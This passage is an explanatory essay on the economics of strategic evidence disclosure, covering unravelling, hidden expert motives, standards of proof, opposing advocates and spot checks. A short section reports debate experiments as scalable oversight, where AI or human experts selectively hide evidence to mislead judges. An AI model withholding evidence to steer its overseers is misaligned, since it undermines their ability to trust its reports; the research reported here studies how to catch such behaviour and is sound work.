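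Later events sometimes reveal that a manager hid evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that investors may learn bad news from another source and fear something worse than the truth. If the manager then publishes figures showing that things are not so bad, investors may realise that the manager had them all along. In the example with q at 0.5, a manager with proof of 0.3 will stay silent while investors believe 0.41, but will disclose it if outside news lowers their estimate to 0.2.

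Principals can also reduce the doubt by asking for something the expert must have, like the certificate from the surgeons' compulsory examination. Grace's principal could not name most of the evidence about open borders, so if a study is missing, the acquaintance may never have read it.

### When the principal does not know which answer the expert wants

A seller wants to sell, so a buyer can tell which evidence the seller would hide. A hired expert's stake can be much harder to guess. An economist asked about open borders may have political views, colleagues or past publications that favour either answer. If the economist leaves out a major study of wages, the principal doesn't know whether to count the omission for or against open borders.

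Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studies a seller who knows how profitable a sale would be, but whose buyer does not. If the sale might bring the seller either a profit or a loss, the seller may stay silent to hide good news when the sale would bring a loss, or to hide bad news when it would bring a profit. In that case, some concealment survives in every equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to an expert who certainly has the evidence and could show all of it. Let *x* be the probability of "yes" that the principal would reach after seeing everything, equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Half of all experts want the principal to believe "yes" and half want "no". In equilibrium, experts who want "yes" show the evidence when *x* is above 0.5, experts who want "no" show it when *x* is below 0.5, and the rest stay silent. Half of all experts therefore hide their evidence,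 and even a sceptical principal learns nothing from their silence, so the principal's estimate stays at 0.5. An expert who wants "yes" and whose evidence gives *x* = 0.4 would only lower that estimate by showing it.

If a proportion *p* of experts want "yes", the cut-off t satisfies

t / (1 − t) = √((1 − p) / p)

When p is 0.9, the cut-off is 0.25, and 30 per cent of experts hide their evidence. By comparison, when there was a one-in-ten chance that the expert had no evidence, 24 per cent of those who had it hid it. A small doubt about the expert's stake is therefore at least as damaging as a small doubt about whether the expert has evidence. A principal who hires an expert on a disputed question may have much more doubt about the stake than this.

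The obvious remedy is to make experts declare their interests. In Onuchic's model, this works if the seller already has the evidence, because full disclosure is the only equilibrium once the buyer knows the seller's motive. Regulators in several countries make financial advisers reveal their commissions, and the UK and the Netherlands have banned commissions for some kinds of adviser.

But transparency about the expert's motive can also remove the reason to gather evidence. Suppose the expert in the example decides whether to study the question before learning which answer will be profitable, as a broker might research a fund before knowing the commission on it. If motives are hidden, an expert who ends up wanting "yes" raises the principal's estimate to 0.75 on average when the evidence is favourable and leaves it at 0.5 when it isn't. The overall average is 0.625, which is 12.5 percentage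 points higher than without evidence. If the principal knows the motive, the expert has to reveal good and bad evidence alike, and the average is 0.5, the same as without studying. An expert whose gain is proportional to the principal's estimate then has no reason to study unless the principal pays for the work. Onuchic proves that in such cases more transparency leads the expert to acquire less precise information.

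Sometimes the informed person can choose a stake to suit the evidence. Gao and Lu (2024), in *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure*, consider an investor who may have found evidence about a company, takes a position in its shares and then decides what to publish. The investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market cannot be sure that the investor has any. An investor who finds bad news can bet that the shares will fall and then profit by publishing the news. An expert whose views or employer fixed the stake in advance cannot adjust it to suit the evidence.

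The principal could also try to outweigh the hidden stake. If the expert might gain up to $20 from either answer, the principal could promise a $30 bonus for a "yes" verdict. Every expert would then prefer "yes", whatever their hidden stake, so the principal could count missing evidence against "yes". This would help the principal learn which answer the evidence supports. The principal needs to know only an upper limit on the stake. However, the expert must trust the principal not to say "no" just to avoid paying the bonus, and must still hold evidence that the principal knows about and has time to examine.

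### Do people read silence sceptically?

Jin and colleagues tested unravelling in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, in a game that met the other conditions. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to a sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender for a higher one. Everyone knew these rules, so the receiver knew that a silent sender had a number to report and wanted a high guess. In theory, senders should report every number from 2 upwards, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

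The 324 participants fell well short of full disclosure. Senders reported about 95 per cent of the 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of the 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of the 2s and 11 per cent of the 1s. Receivers who got no information about their past mistakes guessed about 2.25 on average after silence, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by saying nothing.

Guessing exactly 1 would also have been wrong, because so many senders hid 2s. But the receivers were still too trusting, given what the senders did. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average after silence, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

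The receivers' answers to later questions suggest why. They knew that senders rarely reported a 1 but underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3. Playing both roles did little to correct this. Many people who sensibly hid low numbers as senders didn't suspect others of doing the same when they were receivers. Multiplying the payments by ten did not reduce the receivers' losses either.

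Immediate feedback did help. In one version, both players saw the true number after every round, along with the guess and whether the sender had reported. The average guess after silence fell to 1.9 over the whole session, and by the last 15 rounds the receivers were hardly overestimating. Showing people how often senders in their session had reported each number had no clear effect on their guesses, although it contained the information they needed.

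Grace's principal is unlikely to get the feedback that worked. Jin and colleagues expect unravelling for qualities that buyers quickly discover, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, but doubt it for the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. Someone who asks one question about open borders and never sees the studies the expert left out cannot learn from their mistakes.

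Senders may withhold information even when the receiver is not naive. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, mention an earlier experiment in which a computer played the receiver, to rule out naivety, and the human senders still did not reveal everything. They also report that behaviour tended to move towards full disclosure in experiments where people could learn, as it did when Jin and colleagues gave feedback.

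### Salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to use them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales before and after the change. Every low-fat dressing already had a label, and most of the fattier ones did not, as the first steps of unravelling predict. But the fat content of the unlabelled dressings varied widely, so a missing label did not mean that a dressing was among the fattiest. When the law forced the makers to add labels, the dressings with the most fat lost a significant share of their sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, the new labels could not have put them off.

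Los Angeles County provides a less clear test. In November 1997 a television programme used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card with a hygiene grade. Some cities required restaurants to display the card straight away, while others let owners decide until the city adopted the rule.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie estimate that inspection scores (out of 100) rose by 4.40 points where owners had to display their grade cards and by 3.25 where they could choose. Unravelling would predict similar gains, since an owner who expects customers to assume the worst about a missing card has as much reason to clean the kitchen as one who must display it. But owners under the voluntary rule could also have been preparing for the compulsory one, which most cities adopted within the year.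 Jin and Leslie therefore do not regard the result as strong evidence for or against unravelling.

Their revenue figures are less consistent with a sceptical public. Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent for restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent for those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent for those with a C. Under voluntary display, it rose by 3.3 per cent for restaurants with an A, and the effects of a B or C were not clearly different from that. If customers had assumed that a missing card meant a bad grade, a C should have reduced a restaurant's revenue by about as much under either rule.

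The customers may have had good reasons not to draw that conclusion. Jin and Leslie note that news reports stressed the compulsory rule and did not explain that many cities had left the choice to owners. In the first three months, most restaurants also had no card to display because an inspector had not yet visited. A customer who saw an empty window could not tell whether the restaurant had a card, just as Dye's investors could not tell whether the manager had any news.

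### Showing one thing and hiding another

An expert usually has more than one piece of information, and the payer may notice a missing piece more easily when the expert shows another. Farina and Leccese tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland, who played for 50 rounds without feedback. Half of them played a version of Jin and colleagues' game with one number. In the other half, each sender had two separate numbers from 1 to 5 and could report both, one or neither. The receiver guessed both numbers, and a random draw decided which guess counted for payment.

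| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How often senders reported a 1 | 6% | 16% |
| How often senders reported a 2 | 29% | 51% |
| Average guess after silence about a number | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Senders revealed about twice as much bad news when they had two numbers, reporting 33 per cent of all the 1s and 2s instead of 17 per cent. But in more than a third of rounds they still hid one of the two, usually the lower number.

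The receivers became more trusting with two numbers, even when the sender had reported one and hidden the other. The senders had expected them to be more suspicious. They predicted an average guess of 1.75 for a hidden number when they reported the other, and 1.97 when they reported neither.

The senders therefore disclosed more because they expected scepticism that the receivers did not show. A principal might be able to get more disclosure by telling the expert in advance that gaps will count against the expert's side. The experiment did not test such a warning, and an expert who had dealt with the principal before might know whether to take it seriously.

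## Setting a standard of proof and hiring an opponent

A principal can set a *standard of proof* by telling an expert in advance what evidence will be persuasive. This works on an expert with a stake in the verdict, because the reward for meeting the standard is the verdict the expert wants. The principal can also hire a second expert to argue the opposite side, and that expert may know what the first one left out.

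### Which two items should persuade?

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study an example with five numbered items. Each item supports either "yes" or "no", which gives 32 possible states, and the right answer is the one most items support. An expert who knows all five wants the principal to say "yes" in every state. The expert can show only items that really support "yes", and the principal has time to examine only two.

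If the principal could examine three items, they could require three "yes" items and never be wrong. With two, some mistakes are unavoidable, and how many depends on which pairs the principal accepts.

| Standard for "yes" | States where the principal wrongly says "yes" | States where the principal wrongly says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two items | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two items with consecutive numbers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
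| Two of items 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The first standard fails in all ten states where exactly two items support "yes". The third works because it divides the items into two groups. If three items support "yes", at least two of them must be in the same group, so an expert with the better case can always meet the standard. An expert with only two "yes" items can meet it only if both are in the same group, which is true of four of the ten possible pairs.

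No other standard based on two items does better. Each pair that the principal accepts causes one mistake, in the state where the expert has only that pair, so a standard with four or more acceptable pairs causes at least four mistakes. A standard with three acceptable pairs causes three mistakes of this kind and at least one of the opposite kind. Five items form ten sets of three, and each pair belongs to three of them, so three pairs cover at most nine. An expert whose "yes" items form an uncovered set has the better case but can't prove it. Accepting fewer pairs leaves out even more of these experts.

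The best standard accepts some sets of items and rejects others that are equally informative. Items 1 and 4 are as good a sign of "yes" as items 4 and 5, but the principal accepts only the second pair. An expert who shows 1 and 4 evidently has no two "yes" items in the same group. That expert therefore has at most two "yes" items in total, so the right answer must be "no".

Glazer and Rubinstein find the closest parallel in Fishman and Hagerty's model, where the expert can show only one item. The best rule in that model is to order the items beforehand. If the expert shows the fourth, the principal infers that the first three were unfavourable.

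A principal can set such a standard without knowing what the evidence shows. Someone asking about open borders could name five questions about topics such as wages and public spending in advance, and divide them into two groups. But the expert would need an answer to every question, and the answers would have to be independent and carry about the same weight.

### Checking one claim

In Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the expert can describe all the evidence in words, and the principal then checks one item. In one example, a worker has had two similar jobs. An employer wants to hire the worker if the average performance in the two jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers.

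Suppose that performance in each job is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the employer wants an average of at least 0.5. If the employer always checks the first job and hires anyone who scored at least 0.5 there, a quarter of the decisions will be wrong. If the worker chooses which job to check and the bar stays at 0.5, the worker will choose the better one, and a quarter of the decisions will still be wrong, all in the worker's favour. If the employer raises the bar to two thirds to allow for the worker's choice, only one decision in six is wrong, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better.

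The proof compares three workers. One did well in both jobs, one only in the first job and one only in the second, and the employer wants to hire only the worker who did well in both. If the employer responds to that worker's claim by checking one job, the worker who did well only in that job can make the same claim and get hired. If the employer rejects the claim outright, the worker who did well in both jobs isn't hired. So the chances of a mistake with each of the three workers add up to at least 1 under any rule, including one that picks the job to check at random.

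Choosing at random can nevertheless reduce mistakes. Suppose a worker has done three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and the employer wants to hire anyone who did well in at least two. Without randomness, the employer can do no better than to ask for proof of success in the first or second job, which leads to a mistake in two of the eight possible cases. If the worker instead has to name two successful jobs and the employer tosses a coin to decide which to check, a worker with only one success is caught half the time. There are three such cases, so the expected number of mistakes falls from 2 to 1.5.

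The advantage of randomness is larger when one fact is informative only in combination with another. A lawyer argues that a judge should release a suspect because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each testimony can take ten equally likely forms, there are 100 combinations, and the witnesses agree in ten. The judge can't tell from one testimony whether it matches the other. But the judge can ask the lawyer to state what both witnesses said, investigate one at random and release the suspect if the lawyer described that testimony correctly. When the witnesses agree, the lawyer has to misdescribe one of them and gets caught half the time, so the judge makes an average of five mistakes across the 100 combinations, compared with at least nine without randomness.

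With two facts of any kind, the principal can limit errors to at most a third of requests on average. If fewer than a third of requests deserve to succeed, the principal can refuse them all. Otherwise, the principal can ask for a full account and check one of the two facts at random. At most two thirds of applicants are then undeserving, and each of them must lie about at least one fact. The check catches at least half of them on average, so the principal wrongly accepts at most a third of all applicants.

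Grace's principal would find these rules hard to use because they require the principal to choose which item to check, but her acquaintance makes that choice. The principal would need a way to look up a particular item, as the employer can by calling either of the worker's old bosses.

### When a promise adds nothing

A principal may not want to follow a rule once the expert has spoken. Economists say that a principal who can bind themselves to the rule in advance has *commitment*. In many models of evidence, commitment does not help the principal, because they would want to follow the best rule anyway.

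The standard for five items is such a rule. If experts expect the principal to apply it, those who can show an acceptable pair are right in 16 states out of 20, and those who can't are always wrong, so the principal has no reason to depart from the standard in either case. However, accepting any two items is also an equilibrium, since experts who can show two are right in 16 states out of 26. The expert learns from the announcement which equilibrium to expect, so the announcement is useful even though nothing has to enforce it.

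Glazer and Rubinstein proved that their best rules for checking one of two facts also need no commitment. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend this to a large class of problems with several experts. In one example, a dean has a post to give to one of several departments, all of which want it. Each department has private information about how good an appointment it would make.

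Suppose first that the dean promises nothing and gives the post to the department that looks best. Some departments reveal exactly how good their candidate is. Others reveal less, and the dean treats each of them as average for its group. A department that is better than its group's average would like to prove it, so if it hasn't, it must lack the evidence, and no promise can change that. A department that is worse than average may be hiding evidence, which the dean could get by promising a reward. But the only reward is a better chance of the post, and the dean wants the evidence in order to lower that chance.

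This argument assumes that the principal can reward the expert only through the decision. A principal who can also pay a fee could buy unfavourable evidence and still decide against the expert. A promise to pay would then matter, because a principal who already has the evidence has no reason to pay for it. Ben-Porath and colleagues also assume that experts can present everything they have, which an expert with hundreds of studies and a busy client can't do.

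Commitment can also be valuable when the expert decides what evidence will exist. Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, points out that the results against commitment take the evidence as given. The problem appears in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, where a prosecutor's investigation only just persuades the judge. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 30 who are innocent, which is no better than acquitting everyone and letting 30 guilty ones go.

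If the judge could commit to convicting only when guilt is at least 80 per cent probable, the prosecutor would have to investigate more carefully. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge would then convict all 30 guilty defendants and between seven and eight innocent ones. The judge gains by promising to acquit some defendants who are probably guilty, such as those whose probability of guilt is 70 per cent. If investigating is expensive, a high standard of proof may lead the prosecutor to give up. Preusser shows that the principal (here, the judge) may then have to promise to accept some weak cases too, to make the work worthwhile.

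Commitment can be more valuable with real people than theory predicts. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested a simple game in which one person holds evidence about their own performance and another decides how much to reward them. In theory, it doesn't matter whether the second person fixes the rewards before or after seeing the evidence. In the experiment, fixing them beforehand led to more accurate evaluations and higher rewards for the person with the evidence. Osun and Ozbay's explanation is that some people dislike lying enough to reveal bad evidence even when doing so lowers their reward. Someone who fixes the rewards beforehand can design them to take advantage of this.

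### An expert for each side

Adding an opponent can help a principal who takes evidence at face value. In the ten-coin-flip example, an expert who showed only the three heads could mislead such a principal. A second expert who wants the principal to believe "tails" shows the seven tails. The principal then reaches the verdict that the full evidence supports, without knowing how many flips there were or what either expert wanted.

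Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between experts helps the principal learn the truth. A sophisticated, well-informed principal may not need competition, since unravelling can force even a single expert to reveal everything. For a naive or poorly informed principal, competition is not always enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed. In some other settings, the principal must both hire competing experts and read their evidence sceptically.

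Opposed interests matter in the coin example because if both experts want "heads", neither will mention the seven tails, and hiring the second achieves nothing. Even with opposed experts, a principal who has time for only three flips from each side will see three heads and three tails and remain at even odds. Two opposed experts can always produce such a tie if they have enough flips to choose from.

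### Letting the opponent reply

The principal can do better by letting one expert reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein return to the five items and let each of two opposed experts show one, so the principal still examines only two. If the experts choose at the same time, the best rule leads to five mistakes on average, one more than the best standard for a single expert. If the second expert can reply to the first, the minimum falls to three.

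The table gives a rule that achieves this. The expert for "yes" shows an item that supports "yes". The expert for "no" wins only by replying with one of the listed items, which must support "no".

| Item shown for "yes" | Replies that win for "no" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first expert shows item 4 and the second replies with item 1. The second expert would have won by showing item 2 or 5, so both of those must support "yes", which makes three "yes" items including item 4. The principal has examined two items but learned the value of four, because the second expert's failure to give a better reply reveals the other two. The rule gives the wrong answer in only three states. The principal wrongly says "yes" when only items 1 and 2, or only items 3 and 4, support it, and wrongly says "no" when only items 1, 3 and 5 support "yes".

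Under this rule, neither item 1 nor item 3 is a good answer to the other, although the two are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people already argue this way. They asked students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the students had time to reply with only one city where it had improved. Half of 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of another 62 students chose Brussels.

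Students might have assumed that neighbouring cities have similar schools. A third question ruled that out by using expert reports on which of two television channels had better programmes on each weekday. Of 58 students, 69 per cent preferred Wednesday's report to Thursday's as a reply to a report about Tuesday. Someone who skips Wednesday seems to admit that Wednesday's report favours the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein regard these surveys as suggestive and say more experiments are needed.

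The improvement from four mistakes to three depends on a table that nobody would use in conversation. A simpler rule would require each reply to be about a city in the same group as the city it answers, with the Far Eastern cities in one group and the other three in another. Under that rule, the principal makes seven mistakes, compared with four when a single expert must show two cities from the same group. The principal also makes seven mistakes in a natural equilibrium without an announced rule, where each expert shows the first favourable item on the list that has not yet been passed over. Adding an opponent can therefore lead to more mistakes if the rules of the debate are crude.

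Glazer and Rubinstein mention a much better procedure that works if experts can make claims as well as show items. The first expert names three items and claims that they all support "yes". The second expert wins by showing that one of them supports "no". If "yes" is right, the first expert can name three items that do support it, and the second has no reply. If "no" is right, any list of three must include at least one item that supports "no", and the second expert can show it. The principal never makes a mistake and never examines more than one item.

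The same procedure solves the problem of the eight items, where no contract could reward the truth if the principal could examine only three items chosen by one expert. Suppose the items are in eight numbered files, and an opponent has read them all. The first expert names four files that support "yes". If the answer is no, only three files support "yes", so the opponent can refute the claim by opening one of the four that doesn't. In the larger version, a single expert had to show the principal 301 items. With two opposed experts, the first lists 301 items and the principal needs to read at most one of them to settle the question.

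For this to work, everyone must agree on what is in each numbered file, so that the first expert can't fill the list with items that don't exist. The opponent must also want to win and know the evidence as well as the first expert does. If the two experts collude, as in Gromb and Martimort's model, the opponent can let a false claim pass.

### Paying advocates to search

So far both experts have had a stake in the verdict from the start. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that a principal may want to create opposing stakes when the evidence still has to be found. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, describe a version of the model in which there may be an argument for plan A, an argument for plan B, both or neither. The principal chooses a plan if only the argument for that plan is found, and otherwise keeps things as they are. The fee can depend on the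 decision, which a court can verify, but not on the evidence.

Suppose a search for either argument costs an expert $30 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The principal wants both searches done and pays a single expert a bonus if the decision is to change something.

| What the expert does | Cost | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 0% |
| Looks for one argument | $30 | 40% |
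| Looks for both | $60 | 48% |

The second search raises the chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points, because the two arguments cancel out if the expert finds both. The expert will look for both only if 8 per cent of the bonus covers the $30 cost of the second search, so the bonus must be at least $375. The principal then pays $180 on average for work that costs $60. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second search wouldn't raise the chance at all, and no bonus would persuade the expert to do it.

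Hiring two advocates solves this problem. Each looks for one argument and receives a fee if the principal chooses their plan. An advocate wins by finding an argument when the other does not, which happens 24 per cent of the time, so a fee of $125 covers the cost of searching. The principal pays $60 on average for both searches, a third of what a single expert would cost. Advocates in this model also have no evidence to hide, since they only look for evidence that helps their own side. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan experts are also cheaper than impartial ones when the fee can depend on the evidence they provide.

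Advocates become more expensive when they search for longer and can see each other's progress. If one side finds its argument early, the other can no longer win and may stop searching. Beniers and colleagues show that the principal must then pay for a draw as well as a win. Suppose each advocate can search twice, and the second search succeeds a third of the time if the first fails. Each advocate must receive $90 for a draw and $180 for a win, and keeps $42 on average after costs. If one advocate finishes before the other starts, the principal can adjust the second advocate's fee to what the first found. Each then keeps $6 on average, but the process takes twice as long. Beniers and colleagues compare this arrangement to government budgeting, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

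This argument is about effort, but Grace's acquaintance already has the evidence. Paying two such people to win would give them reasons to show different items but would not produce new ones. Paying two opponents would help more if nobody had studied the question yet.

### Cross-examination

An opponent can attack the other side's evidence without having any of their own. In Fluet and Lanzi (2026), *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, a party to a lawsuit may show one piece of evidence while hiding a second, conclusive piece that would lose them the case. The opposing lawyer can ask questions designed to suggest that the party is hiding something, though honest witnesses sometimes give that impression under questioning too.

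Cross-examination alone does not improve the court's decisions, even before it affects anyone's behaviour. Suppose a court hears 100 plaintiffs with similar evidence, 70 of whom deserve to win. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all of them and is wrong 30 times. The defendants' lawyers want as many plaintiffs as possible to lose. If they have enough control over the questions, they will design a test that all 30 undeserving plaintiffs fail, along with 30 of the deserving ones. A plaintiff who fails is then as likely to be undeserving as deserving, which is just enough for the court to find against them. The court is still wrong 30 times, but now it wrongly rejects deserving plaintiffs. The lawyers have used the same method as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

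In Fluet and Lanzi's full model, cross-examination makes the average decision worse because it gives both sides less reason to look for evidence. The plaintiff may find evidence and still lose, and the defendant can win by discrediting the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding their own.

The remedy is to let the first side's lawyer question the witness again. This second round restores the credibility of honest witnesses more often than that of dishonest ones. If it saved the cases of 15 of the 30 deserving plaintiffs and five of the undeserving ones, the court would be wrong 20 times instead of 30. Parties would still gather less evidence than without cross-examination, so the overall effect depends on whether the reduction in errors outweighs the loss of evidence. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that courts that allow cross-examination should also allow this reply. A principal who hires a critic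 should likewise let the first expert respond.

### Opposed experts whose claims nobody can check

Two opponents can convey some information even if they have no evidence. *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a principal choosing between two options, each with an advocate. Each option's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only its advocate knows it. Both advocates want to win whatever the truth is, and neither can prove anything.

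The principal asks each advocate for a number and chooses the option with the higher one, unless the two numbers differ by more than 0.5, in which case the principal chooses the option with the lower one. Every report wins half the time under this rule, so an advocate gains nothing by exaggerating. For example, a report of 0.25 wins if the other is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and a report of 0.9 wins if the other is between 0.4 and 0.9. The advocates may as well be honest, and if they are, the principal chooses the better option 75 per cent of the time.

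To keep the advocates honest, the principal must commit to choosing the worse option whenever the gap is large. Kattwinkel and colleagues find an equilibrium without commitment in which the principal is right about 59 per cent of the time. The advocates also gain nothing from honesty, so even a slight preference for exaggeration would end it.

The method works only if each advocate knows something that the other can't predict. Two experts who have read the same studies of open borders would not meet this condition. Shared knowledge helps the principal when an opponent can expose a false claim by producing a piece of evidence, but it makes honest reports harder to get when nobody can prove anything.

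### Experiments with one expert and with two

Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, directly tested the value of an opponent. They gave human judges difficult questions about a text the judges had not read. The judges saw only arguments from experts who had read the text and short quotations the experts chose from it. In one condition, a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. In the other, two experts argued for different answers, one of which was correct.

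Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after hearing two experts debate and 74 per cent after hearing one expert. The debates were also shorter, at 68 per cent of the length of the conversations with a single expert. Judges who heard only one expert still scored well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so selected quotations were useful.

Michael and colleagues attributed 52 per cent of errors with a single expert to the expert hiding the relevant evidence from the judge, and 46 per cent of errors in debates to mistakes by the expert arguing for the correct answer. More skilful experts should be better at hiding evidence but should also make fewer mistakes when they are right. Consistent with this, human experts produced better results in debates, and worse results as single experts, than less skilful AI experts did.

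Two studies from 2024 used AI systems as the experts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found that human judges who had not read the text the questions were about answered correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent of the time without help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues also used AI systems as the judges and tried a wider range of questions. Debate produced more accurate answers than a single expert arguing for a randomly assigned side. But on questions where the experts had no text that the judge lacked, debate was not consistently more accurate than the judge answering alone.

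Random assignment makes a single expert look worse than many real ones, since it forces the expert to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the experts choose which answer to defend. Wrong answers still convinced the judges less often in debates than with a single expert. In all these experiments, the two debating experts also never defended the same answer, an advantage that a principal can't take for granted. A customer who consults two roofers loses that protection if both want to replace the roof.

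Judges who already hold firm opinions are a harder test of debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it, with help from either one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Judges were more accurate with two advisers. The improvement was larger for people with mainstream views, but sceptics who had started with the wrong answer also moved towards the right one.

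## Spot checks, and what happens when the payer wants a particular answer

Hiring an opponent means paying two experts every time. A principal who can afford to investigate only some reports may do better with *spot checks*. In each check, the principal looks for either the true answer or the items the expert withheld. If the expert can't tell in advance which reports the principal will check, a few checks can keep the expert honest in every report.

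### How often to check

Suppose the expert gains g by misreporting, the principal checks with probability π, and the expert pays a penalty F if a check exposes the misreport. Misreporting then brings a gain of g and an expected loss of πF, so honesty pays if

πF ≥ g

If the gain is $1,000 and the penalty is $10,000, checking one answer in ten is enough, assuming the expert keeps the gain even after being caught. If the check comes before the principal acts on the answer, an expert who is caught also loses the gain, so checking one answer in eleven is enough.

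In theory, a large enough penalty would let the principal check as rarely as they liked. With a penalty of $1 million, one check in 1,000 would deter the same expert. But few experts could pay that much, and many contracts only let the principal withhold the fee, which is then the largest possible penalty. If the fee is $2,000, the principal has to check half of all reports. If it is $800, even checking every report won't deter an expert who keeps the $1,000.

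The principal can raise the fee to have more to take away. Suppose a check costs $9,000. If the expert can lose $10,000, the checks cost an average of $900 per report. If the expert can lose only the fee, the cheapest combination is paying a $3,000 fee and checking one report in three, which costs the principal a total of $6,000 per report, still less than investigating every time.

Checks can also be wrong. Suppose a check catches nine misreports in ten but also wrongly flags one honest expert in ten. With the $10,000 penalty, the principal then has to check one report in eight. An honest expert expects to lose $125 per report to mistaken penalties and will want that added to the fee. Even a perfect check of the true answer would penalise some honest experts, because a verdict based on all the evidence is sometimes false. Checking for withheld items avoids penalising honest experts for this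 bad luck.

The principal also has to go through with the checks. If they work, every report is honest, and a principal who knows this has no reason to spend $9,000 on a check. An expert who foresees this will start to misreport. Suppose acting on a false answer would cost the principal $90,000, a check would prevent the loss, and any penalty goes to a third party. The principal is willing to check only if at least one report in ten is false, and in equilibrium exactly one in ten is. To do better, the principal has to commit to checking, for example by paying an independent inspector in advance to check a fixed share of reports.

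### What a check has to find

Confirming that the shown items are genuine does not count as a check here, because they are genuine whether or not the expert is honest. However often the principal confirms them, the expert never pays the penalty.

Suppose again that the expert has eight files, five supporting the true answer and three the false one, and that the principal can usually read only three. In one case out of ten, the principal has time to demand a fourth file supporting the answer the expert named. An expert who named the false answer has no fourth file to show and pays the penalty. A penalty of $10,000 again deters an expert who would gain $1,000 by naming the false answer, although the principal reads only 3.1 files on average.

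A principal who can choose the file needs to read even less. The expert names an answer, and the principal opens one of the eight files at random and pays a bonus if it supports that answer. Naming the true answer earns the bonus five times in eight, and naming the false answer earns it three times in eight. A bonus of more than $4,000 therefore outweighs a $1,000 stake in the false answer. The same bonus works with 500 items on one side and 300 on the other, where a principal who let the expert choose the items had to examine 301. One random item is weak evidence for either answer, but the principal can base the fee on it and learn the answer from the expert's report.

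Grace's principal has no list of files to choose from, so would have to find the answer independently. For a question about open borders, that could cost far more than the expert's fee, even if the principal did it only one time in ten.

### The theory of costly verification

Robert Townsend began the economic study of such checks in 1979 with *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In a simple version of his model, a lender must pay for an audit to see what a borrower earned. If audits cannot be random, the cheapest contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't make it. Borrowers who pay in full gain nothing by lying, so auditing them would waste money. Similarly, a principal who knows that the expert wants "yes" never needs to check a "no". If the two answers are equally common, this halves the number of checks.

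More recent work combines checking with advice about where to look. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who must choose one of several options and can pay to inspect any of them. An agent knows what each option is worth but has different preferences and may lie. Suppose one of 100 options is worth $10,000, the rest are worth nothing, and each inspection costs $300. A principal searching alone would need about 50 inspections on average, costing $15,000. If the principal asks the agent to propose an option and promises to reject a worthless one, one inspection is enough.

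When inspections are very expensive, the principal may do better to choose the option with the highest average value without inspecting anything. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that if consulting the agent is free, the better of these two policies gives the principal at least a third of what the best possible policy would. The agent's advice is most useful when there are many options, because it tells the principal which one to inspect. It helps much less with a yes-or-no question, because checking the proposed answer means investigating the whole question.

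### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

So far the payer has wanted the truth. Often, though, the payer wants a particular answer, and someone else relies on the report. People usually mean this case when they say that whoever pays the expert decides the answer. For example, a factory that must prove to a regulator that it is clean would rather hire an inspector who finds that it is.

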